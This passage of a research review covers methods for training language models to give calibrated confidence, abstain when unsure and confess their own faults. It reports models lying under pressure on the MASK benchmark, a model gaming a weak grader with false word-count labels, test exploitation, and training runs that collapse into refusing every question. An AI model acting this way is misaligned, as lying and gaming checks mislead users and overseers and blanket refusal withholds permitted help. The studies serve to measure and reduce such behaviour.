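| The same, with classifier | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

On mathematics, plain RLCR had the same ECE as the separate classifier but was worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. On other subjects, its Brier score was 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50% confidence.

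The warm-up improved every measure of confidence but lowered out-of-domain accuracy by seven percentage points. Damani and colleagues first suspected that the model had lost knowledge, but when they read its responses, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%, but also raised the ECE back to 0.21 and lowered the AUROC to 0.62. Some of the warm-up's apparent improvement in confidence measures may therefore have come from the model assigning low confidence to these nonsensical answers, which are easy to identify as wrong.

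### Separating the reasoning from the reward

RLCR changes the reward and also changes the prompt to ask for an analysis of the uncertainty. To separate the effects of these changes, Damani and colleagues tested both HotpotQA-trained models with and without the analysis.

| Model | Accuracy | Average length in tokens | HotpotQA Brier | HotpotQA ECE | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no analysis | 63.0% | 92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
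| Ordinary, with analysis | 62.3% | 224 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| RLCR, no analysis | 61.7% | 113 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| RLCR, with analysis | 62.1% | 249 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Adding the analysis to the ordinary model lowered its HotpotQA ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 without writing any analysis. The reward therefore produced most of the improvement, and a developer who wants to cut costs can drop the analysis and keep most of the benefit. In the prompt experiment by Yoon and colleagues, removing the passage about confidence likewise changed little.

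The RLCR model wrote analyses throughout its training and omitted them only in the test. It may have learned from writing them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the reward would work on a model that had never written them. The ordinary model wasn't trained to write analyses and might have used them better if it had been.

The ablation also reports no AUROC, so it is hard to say how much the analysis helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones. At this accuracy, stating 62% every time would give a Brier score of 0.24. The RLCR model scored 0.23 without the analysis, which is only slightly better, and 0.21 with it. The analysis may therefore improve discrimination more than the ECE figures suggest.

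Another experiment supports the view that calibration is the easier part to learn. Damani and colleagues started from the ordinary model and trained only its analysis and confidence figure, using the Brier score. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUROC reached only 0.53, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right but could barely tell which answers were right. Training the answers and the confidence together gave an AUROC of 0.69. Damani and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of reward reinforce each other, or that a model already trained for accuracy is a poor starting point.

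They also tested whether the analyses help predict if an answer is correct. They trained one set of classifiers on responses with an analysis, after removing the confidence figure, and another set on responses without one. Classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted correctness better with the analysis, while those with 7 billion did equally well either way. Apparently, a sufficiently capable classifier can find the same warning signs in the solution itself, and the analysis makes them easier to detect.

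### Other and larger models

RLCR also worked, though less well, with two other models that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA. For OLMo-2-7B, ECE was 0.09 with RLCR and 0.38 with ordinary reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.23 with RLCR and 0.36 with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both models had an AUROC of only 0.58 on HotpotQA, but their AUROC was higher out-of-domain, at 0.65 and 0.71.

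He and colleagues, who work mostly at ByteDance, trained the largest model tested with RLCR, the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B. They used RLCR as a baseline for a rival method that trains models to abstain. They report average overconfidence instead of ECE. To calculate it, they set accuracy targets from 0 to 90%, kept only the RLCR answers whose stated confidence reached each target, and averaged the amounts by which accuracy fell short. Ordinary reinforcement learning had an average shortfall of 0.045 over all questions, and RLCR had one of 0.025. Both methods reached 64% accuracy.

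The improvement did not extend to obscure facts, where users most need a warning. On SimpleQA-Verified, where the model got 9% of the questions right, the shortfall was 0.367 with RLCR and 0.372 without. On AA-Omniscience, another set of difficult factual questions, it was 0.270 with RLCR and 0.265 without.

For a 4-billion-parameter model, RLCR looks worse than ordinary training on the same measure (0.090 against 0.049). This is probably an artefact, because the RLCR figure is exactly 0.090 on four of the eight question sets, including GSM8K, where the model got 93% right. That would happen if the model never stated a confidence of 90% or more and the researchers counted the accuracy of zero answers as zero. On a score that also credits correct answers, RLCR did better than ordinary training at this size (0.235 against 0.167).

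*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several runs in which an RLCR-style reward failed to calibrate Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. In the longest run, of 437 steps, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The paper notes that these runs were only lightly tuned. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model already shows sometimes. If every response to a question states about 92% confidence, training has no lower figure to reward. Fine-tuning on written examples, which can supply lower figures, reduced the same model's ECE to 0.031 on the kind of question it trained on.

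### RL-ARC and a score for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to improve on RLCR by asking for two figures, one for the answer and one for the reasoning behind it. The model gives both after it has finished reasoning. Call the confidence in the answer a and the confidence in the reasoning r. The reward is the RLCR reward for a, minus an extra penalty:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0.4\,(a-r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ 0.15\,r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

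The penalty pulls the two figures together when the answer is right and discourages confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. Training doesn't grade the reasoning itself, so r is in effect a second forecast of whether the answer is right.

The added terms make the reward no longer quite proper. When a model has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is highest at a = 0.57 and r = 0.46, so the reward favours slight underconfidence. That can lower the ECE of a model that would otherwise be overconfident on new tasks, without making it better at spotting its errors.

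Lee and Lee trained three models on mathematics problems. The out-of-domain results are averages over six sets of factual and general reasoning questions.

| Model and training | Maths accuracy | Maths ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain AUROC | Out-of-domain ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.54 | 0.20 |
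| Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-8B, RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Llama-8B, ordinary | 59.5% | 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Llama-8B, RLCR | 52.1% | 0.29 | 42.1% | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Llama-8B, RL-ARC | 56.7% | 0.25 | 43.3% | 0.64 | 0.19 |

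The RLCR rows are an independent replication. RLCR greatly reduced out-of-domain ECE in all three models, though the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost seven percentage points of accuracy on mathematics. RL-ARC recovered more than half of that loss.

RL-ARC's advantage over RLCR in confidence is less clear. Out-of-domain ECE fell in all three models, but AUROC rose only for Qwen3-8B. In an ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, training with only the penalty for wrong answers gave an out-of-domain ECE of 0.15. Training with only the term for right answers gave 0.21, no better than RLCR. The gain therefore came from the penalty, which pushes confidence down. RL-ARC's Brier score for this model was 0.26, still slightly worse than the 0.25 from always stating 50%.

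Lee and Lee address this worry with a control that shuffled the trained model's confidence figures among its answers. Shuffling raised the out-of-domain ECE from 0.16 to 0.19 and the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27, so the original figures carried some information about individual answers. But the shuffled figures, which carry no such information, still scored marginally better than RLCR's real ones, which had an ECE of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.28. A small difference in ECE between two such methods is therefore weak evidence of which model better recognises its mistakes.

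### Answers with more than one claim

All these rewards need a single answer that a program can mark, and a long response with many claims doesn't have one. Linguistic calibration aims to make the wording of a response reflect how likely its claims are to be true. According to Damani and colleagues, an early version by Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2022) used a probe to estimate the model's confidence and trained the model to write its response to fit the estimate.

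Tan and colleagues mention a newer method for longer answers, by Zhang and colleagues (not the team that tested R-Tuning). The model gives a confidence figure for each sentence, and a log score compares that figure with a judgement of whether the sentence is true. Such a reward also needs a term for usefulness, because otherwise a model could score well by writing only obvious truths with 100% confidence.

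*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to questions with several plausible answers. The model lists a fixed number of different answers and gives a confidence figure for each. Its reward is one point per correct answer, minus the average squared error of the confidence figures. For a patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, it might answer tuberculosis (40%), pneumonia (30%) and bronchitis (30%).

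Trained on medical cases with this reward, Qwen3-8B listed more correct diagnoses on average than single-answer RLCR sampled three times per case (0.77 against 0.65), and it used 510 tokens instead of 1,378. But the first diagnosis on the list was right in only 43% of cases, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The list would be more useful to a doctor who wants several possibilities to test, but less useful to one who reads only the first diagnosis.

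## Reinforcement learning that rewards saying "I don't know"

RLCR trains a model to answer every question and give a confidence score, so users still see its wrong answers. Other researchers let the model decline to answer during training and reward "I don't know" more than a wrong answer.

### The three-way reward

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and an abstention earns r. As in the I-CALM prompt, a model with probability q of being right expects 2q − 1 points from answering, so answering pays only if

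$$2q - 1 > r, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

When the abstention reward r is 0, the model should answer if its chance of being right is above 50%. This threshold rises to 65% when r is 0.3 and falls to 25% when r is −0.5. Developers can also keep r at 0 and subtract λ points for a wrong answer, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ). This applies the confidence-target rule in training instead of in a prompt.

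Most of the studies below use a training method called GRPO. The model produces a group of responses to each question, often eight. GRPO scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If abstentions earn more than wrong answers but less than right ones, three abstentions become more likely in a group with five wrong answers and less likely in a group with five right answers. If the reward instead treated abstentions as errors, the model would learn nothing from the group with five wrong answers, because all eight responses would earn the same reward.

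### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) set r to 0. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of factual questions, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. They also trained a copy of each model with a reward only for right answers. The table gives Llama's averages over the four sets.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
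| No documents, trained for accuracy | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| No documents, TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| With documents, prompt only | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| With documents, trained for accuracy | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| With documents, TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The copy trained for accuracy almost never abstains, so its answers show roughly what the model would say if it had to answer everything. Compared with that copy, TruthRL without documents withheld 68% of Llama's errors and 16% of its right answers, which gives an abstention quality J of about 0.52. With documents, J was about 0.46, and Qwen's values were similar. These estimates are rough because the two copies were trained separately, but random abstention would give a J near 0, so TruthRL taught the models to choose reasonably well which questions to decline.

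TruthRL did less well on the hardest questions, those in MuSiQue, which require a model to combine several facts. Both models gave more wrong answers than right ones on this set, with or without documents, so they would have scored higher under TruthRL's reward by always abstaining. Without documents, Qwen abstained on 91% of the questions.

### Raising the reward for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026), Jha, Mahajan and colleagues varied r to see how strongly it affects a model. They trained Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B on about 8,000 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, and added "I don't know" as a fifth option. The prompt told the models to answer only if certain.

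| Model | Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B | untrained, no fifth option | n/a | 46.8% | 53.2% | n/a |
| Granite 2B | untrained | n/a | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite 2B | −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% |
| Granite 2B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite 2B | 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite 2B | 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
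| Qwen 4B | untrained, no fifth option | n/a | 67.5% | 32.5% | n/a |
| Qwen 4B | untrained | n/a | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen 4B | −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 4B | −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| Qwen 4B | 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen 4B | 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

When abstaining earned −0.5 points, neither model abstained. That is the best policy, since even a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. When abstaining earned 0 points, Granite abstained on 78% of the questions, but 71% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 47% before training, so it had learned something about which questions to decline. At 0.3 points, it declined every question, including ones it could probably have answered well enough to earn more than 0.3 points.

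Qwen's best result was at 0.3, where it abstained on 41% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. Abstention was selective, with J at about 0.39, yet nearly half of the answers Qwen withheld would have been right, judging by the untrained model.

At the lower rewards, training made Qwen worse overall. With r at 0, it gave about as many wrong answers as the untrained model with the fifth option (27.0% against 27.3%), but its share of right answers was almost ten percentage points lower. The test had only about 100 questions, so chance could explain part of the gap. Still, the results don't support the paper's broader claim that moderate rewards consistently reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy.

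The method did not teach the model to abstain on open-ended mathematics. Even when allowed to say "I don't know", untrained Granite did so on only 0.03% of the problems. At that rate, a group of eight responses contains an abstention about once in 400 problems, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. After training with r at −0.25, the model never abstained. Its share of wrong answers still fell from 54% to 34%, because it solved more problems.

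Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know". In one version, they made that the target response for a random 30% of the training questions. After reinforcement learning, Granite got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, errors fell by 8 percentage points and right answers by 31. The other version followed R-Tuning in using "I don't know" as the target for questions the model had got wrong. It did worse still, getting 21% right and 34% wrong. Even with a reward that almost eliminated abstention, this version got only a quarter of the problems right, so the fine-tuning had apparently made the model worse at mathematics.

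### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that giving abstention the same reward on every question drives models into an "abstention trap". Early in training, the groups of responses that contain abstentions mostly contain no right answers, so training keeps making abstention more likely. In one of the paper's runs with TruthRL's reward, Llama 3.1 8B soon declined every question. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward and learning stops.

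KARL therefore makes the reward depend on the group of responses. If at least one response is right, right answers earn 1 and everything else, including abstention, loses 1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers lose 1. In the first of two training stages, half of the questions use this reward and the other half use an ordinary reward for right answers, under which abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer. In the second stage, all questions use the group-based reward.

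This reward favours answering at a much lower chance of being right than TruthRL's does. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight attempt an answer, each with probability q of being right. If the eighth also attempts one, its expected reward is 2q − 1. If it abstains, it scores 1 when the other seven are all wrong and −1 otherwise, so its expected reward is 2(1 − q)⁷ − 1. Answering therefore has the higher expected reward when q exceeds (1 − q)⁷, which happens when q is above about 20%. The reward can therefore treat a question as known even when the model usually gets it wrong.

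The table shows results for Llama after training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. BioASQ contains biomedical questions and was not part of the training.

| Reward | Natural Questions, right | Wrong | "I don't know" | BioASQ, right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 55.8% | 43.9% | 0.3% |
| Accuracy only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 66.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
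| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 39.0% | 4.0% | 57.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 57.7% | 9.5% | 32.8% |

KARL kept more right answers than TruthRL's reward but also let through more wrong ones. With the accuracy-only copy again as the standard, J on Natural Questions was nearly the same for KARL (0.38) and TruthRL (0.36), while on BioASQ KARL was clearly better (0.60 against 0.47). For Qwen2.5-7B, KARL was better on Natural Questions (0.33 against 0.24) but worse on BioASQ (0.15 against 0.24). KARL reliably made the models less cautious, but there is no consistent evidence that it made them better at choosing which answers to withhold.

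A test of the two-stage schedule produced the same failure as Granite's mathematics training. When the first stage rewarded only correct answers, the model stopped saying "I don't know" altogether, and the second stage did not restore that behavior.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, use the group in a more gradual way. They keep TruthRL's reward and calculate $\hat{p}$, the share of right answers among the responses that attempted one. After GRPO has scaled the rewards, they add

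$$1 - 2\hat{p}$$

to the value of each abstention. This adds 1 if every attempt failed, nothing if half succeeded, and −1 if all did. They make the adjustment after the scaling because a larger reward for abstention would raise the group's average and so weaken the training signal for the few right answers to hard questions. The adjustment changes sign at 50%, the same threshold that TruthRL's reward sets, so it pushes harder in each direction without changing when abstention pays.

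TIAR's gains on AbstentionBench were small. They were measured by F1, which combines the share of questions calling for abstention that a model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted. TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 subsets. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The paper claims the best scores in five of six categories, but it includes ties and counts a category if TIAR led with either of two models. Each result also comes from a single training run. AbstentionBench mostly tests whether models notice questions that are defective or that nobody can answer, so it doesn't show whether TIAR targets the limits of a model's own knowledge.

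Rewarding refusal is also difficult with search agents, because they take several steps to look for evidence before answering but can refuse without taking any. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia. Wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, so answering has the higher expected reward whenever q, the chance of being right, is above r, the reward for refusing. With r at 0.05, an agent should therefore answer if it has more than a 5% chance of being right. Yet an agent trained this way from scratch refused 99.9% of the questions, while one trained with r at 0 got 49% right.

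The collapse did not occur when they first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 examples of successful searching by a stronger model. They then tried a reward that depends on the question. Before this training, they measure how often an agent that never abstains gets each question right. If the success rate is p, abstaining earns

$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 1, answering pays above a success rate of 50%, and with γ at 0.2, above about 25%. A further correction lowers the reward for abstaining whenever the agent refuses more often than these success rates imply, and raises it when the agent refuses too rarely.

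With γ at 0.2, the agent refused 19% of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from 44% to 28%, and its right answers only from 55% to 53%, so it mostly refused questions it would have got wrong. Much of this improvement came from the fine-tuning rather than the adaptive reward. A fixed reward of 0.2 after the same fine-tuning gave 49% right and 27% wrong. The adaptive reward gave about four percentage points more right answers at nearly the same error rate, but at stricter settings the two methods performed about equally well.

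### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, accept that no single threshold suits every use and train a separate model for each penalty. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, keeps r at 0 and varies λ, the penalty for a wrong answer.

They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. With λ at 0, about 15% of its answers were wrong and it almost never abstained. With λ at 1, it declined about 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and fewer than 2% of its responses were wrong. With λ at 10, abstention on the easier puzzles rose to 97% early in training and then fell to 10%, while abstention on the harder ones stayed above 95%. With λ at 20, the model eventually declined every puzzle.

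They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder competition problems in MATH.

| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.6% | 11.4% | near 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered the share of right answers by one percentage point, which gives a J of about 0.44. The few abstentions were well targeted, but more than half of the errors remained. At a penalty of 10, about three quarters of the withheld answers would have been right, judging by the model trained without a penalty. A model that faces this penalty should decline any problem it has less than a 91% chance of solving, so the high share of right answers among those withheld doesn't by itself show that the model abstained too often.

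Training several models is inconvenient, so Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with the penalty stated in the prompt. It abstained only slightly more when the stated penalty was higher, and it didn't match the separate models. They found the separate models more useful in sequence, with the most cautious model trying each problem first and the next most cautious trying if it abstained. On MATH, this sequence got 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. On the island puzzles, asking the model trained with λ at 1 again whenever it abstained raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it could solve many of the puzzles it had first abstained on.

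### Why training can end in constant abstention

Several of these runs ended with a model that declined every question, even though it could have earned more reward by answering the ones it knew. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, August 2026) explains how this can happen.

Let p be the probability that a model attempts a given question, and let v be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The expected score for answering is m = q − (1 − q)λ. Developers usually add an anchor, a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, whose log-odds were $v_0$. For a single question, training changes v at the rate

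$$\frac{dv}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\bigl[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\bigr].$$

Everything in the brackets is multiplied by p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the model stops answering. The reward for answering a question the model knows and the anchor that should pull the model back then both have almost no effect.

This would do little harm if the model could learn about each question separately, because v would rise on the questions where m is positive. But the same parameters govern all its decisions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 20% chance on the rest, and an error costs 4.5 points. It expects 0.45 points from answering an easier question and −3.4 from answering a harder one. The losses on the harder questions dominate and lower its probability of answering either kind. By the time the model has stopped answering the harder questions, it may have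 stopped answering the easier ones too, with too little signal left to recover. Meanwhile, its average reward rises from −1.48 towards 0, so a developer who watches only the reward sees steady improvement.

Che and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia. They tracked 500 questions that the model answered correctly at least 94% of the time on average when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would attempt one of them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. Its forced answers stayed just as accurate, so it was not abstaining because it didn't know the answers. When they removed the reward signal from the harder training questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering as quickly but began again after more than 6,000 steps.

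Under this analysis, a model collapses into abstaining only if answering every question would score worse on average than abstaining. Jha and colleagues' results fit this. Granite, which got 47% of the medical questions right, declined every question when the threshold was 65% and most when it was 50%, but few when it was 37.5%. Qwen got 67.5% right, just above the 65% threshold, and kept answering.

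Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. When a model rarely answers, a typical group of eight contains one answer and seven abstentions. After the division, a right answer has a value of +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whatever the penalty for wrong answers. A penalty of 9 then works like a penalty of 1, so training favours answering above 50% confidence instead of above 90%.

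Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its penalty is already 1 and its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn a positive reward on average. The second reason is uncertain because, before TruthRL training, both models gave more wrong answers than right ones on the test questions when they had no documents. If the training questions were similar, the condition for collapse held and something else prevented it.

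Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training, reward both correctness and an accurate confidence estimate, and apply a threshold only when the model is in use. This resembles RLCR, but correctness must count for more than the confidence score. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69% and the Brier score fell from 0.27 to 0.22. However, a simple classifier read the confidence from the model's activations, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would learn to state it in words.

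### Whether abstention needs training at all

Zhang and colleagues, who found that a confidence cutoff did better than R-Tuning, ran the same test on TruthRL. When both methods answered the same share of questions, TruthRL did better than a cutoff applied to the model without TruthRL training. Its average false-answer rate was 26.9%, against 31.3% for a cutoff based on semantic entropy.

They then checked whether TruthRL made fewer errors because it gave better answers or because it was better at choosing which questions to decline. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the untrained model had got 84.3% wrong, compared with 84.6% for the semantic-entropy cutoff. TruthRL was therefore no better at choosing what to decline, and its whole advantage came from better answers.

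This suggested a simpler method, called TAPS, which trains models only for accuracy and then withholds their least confident answers. When a probe measured confidence, TAPS had a lower false-answer rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, by 1.5 percentage points on average. That lead came from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, where it averaged 5 percentage points. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. Training models to abstain therefore seems unnecessary for good results on such questions, though it is not clearly worse than TAPS.

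TruthRL's abstention reward also gives far less control over coverage than a movable cutoff does. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which should have moved the confidence threshold for answering from 25% to 75%. Coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama on PopQA, it rose from 38% to 46% as the abstention reward increased. GRPO's scaling probably explains much of this, because in a group containing only wrong answers and abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the same scaled rewards for any abstention reward above −1. Coverage may have changed more on the medical questions because guesses among four options are often right, so more groups contained all three outcomes.

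A model trained with TruthRL, like an R-Tuned model, is still simpler to use because it declines questions on its own. Zhang and colleagues tested only questions answered from memory and left retrieval and search agents to future work.

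## Training models to report their own errors and misconduct

The rewards in the last two sections depend on whether an answer is right, so they don't address a model that knows the right answer but states a different one, or one that breaks an instruction and then reports having followed it. Suppose a coding assistant is right on 80% of the trivia questions it answers with 80% confidence, but claims to have run tests that it skipped. Its confidence in those answers is calibrated, but its account of its own work is false. Researchers therefore test and train honesty about conduct separately.

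### Testing honesty apart from accuracy

In MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, each of the 1,500 examples concerns a fact that an evaluator can check, and most follow three steps:

1. A prompt gives the model a reason to state something false. In one example, the model plays a member of Joe Biden's campaign staff, and a voter asks whether Biden kept his promise to cancel $10,000 of student debt per person.
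2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask neutral questions about the same fact to find out what the model believes.
3. Another language model reads the responses and records what each one asserts. A program then compares the results. If the model told the voter "yes" but answers "no" to the neutral questions, the program counts a lie.

The facts about student debt affect only a separate accuracy score, which compares them with the model's belief. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 86.4% of them, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

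The table shows some of the results from March 2025. "Neither" means the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. The last column, calculated from the published figures, excludes those cases.

| Model | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Neither | Lies as share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2% | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1% | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |
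| GPT-4o | 78.6% | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 67% |
| Grok 2 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0% | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |

The official honesty score, 1 minus the share of lies, is 87% for Llama 3.2 1B and 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mainly because the smaller model rarely had a consistent belief or gave a clear reply. This distorts the paper's best-known finding, that models trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the link between computation and dishonesty weakened but did not disappear. In a stricter test, which counted a model as lying if it lied in any of ten attempts, leaving out those cases removed the link. The safer conclusion is that greater knowledge did not make models more honest.

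The MASK study also questioned GPT-4o about the answers it had just given, using a follow-up meant to remove the pressure to lie. GPT-4o's replies agreed with MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. The model could therefore often identify its own lies, an ability that training could use.

### Newer scores and what counts as a lie

Some later models score much higher. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 with reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 82.1 with reasoning and 72.3 without. The best score is 96.3, barely above the 96.1 that Scale AI listed in September 2025, so the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models well. A model can also score high while being evasive. According to Scale Labs, about 25% to 35% of a model's responses are evasive or come without a consistent belief. If that range holds for the top-scoring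 model, it states its belief plainly in only 61% to 71% of cases.

Newer models are not always more honest. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one researcher's project, reports that most of the seven newer models it tested still combine high accuracy with low honesty, as earlier models did, while two are clearly more honest. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew were false.

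The dishonesty rates reported for xAI's Grok models may depend heavily on how lying is defined. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, gives a rate of 71.9% on MASK for Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model from 2025. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training for honesty reduced lying. By August 2026, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* from SpaceXAI, xAI's new name, reported rates of 1.9% for Grok 4.6 and 0.7% for Grok 4.5. But the company had changed the grading so that obvious role-play no longer counted as lying. Without scores for the same model under both grading methods, nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the training.

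Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition of a lie, but they built it into the scenarios instead of checking for it in each response. This supports the change, since a model that plays a campaign worker may be following the user's script. But the voter in the example would be deceived either way, which is a reason against the change. Which grading is better depends on whether one wants to assess the model's intent or the risk to the people who read its output.

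### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report its own faults. After the model has answered, a further message tells it to write a confession. The report has three parts:

- every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed,
- an analysis of whether the answer followed each one,
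- any uncertainties or difficult judgements along the way.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. Neither this score nor the content of the confession affects the reward for the answer.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for code that passes a set of tests, and it passes by exploiting a flaw in them. If it lost the point for admitting this, training would favour concealment. When the answer and the confession are rewarded separately, the model keeps the point and earns more for an honest report. Training also doesn't encourage the model to cheat in order to have something to confess, because the confession's reward does not reinforce the answer.

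A model could still try to fool the reward model that grades its confession, but in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue that telling the truth is usually easier. Suppose an attempt at a hard coding problem has a 10% chance of success, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the task's grader. The trick is then more likely to be rewarded. A false denial might also fool the confession grader half the time. But a model that cheated can point to the line of code where it did so, and if the confession grader accepts that admission more than half the time, admitting the cheating is more likely to be rewarded than denying it.

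OpenAI tested this argument by deliberately using a weak grader. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of the true length, marking one 11-word sentence "(12)", and the grader, which was bad at counting, often accepted these labels. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate over the training, until the model admitted nearly every failure. Barak and colleagues report that confessions were also highly accurate when the model had kept to the word counts, so it was not confessing to everything. The result fits the argument well, but a wrong word count is unusually easy to verify once someone points it out.

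### What confessions miss

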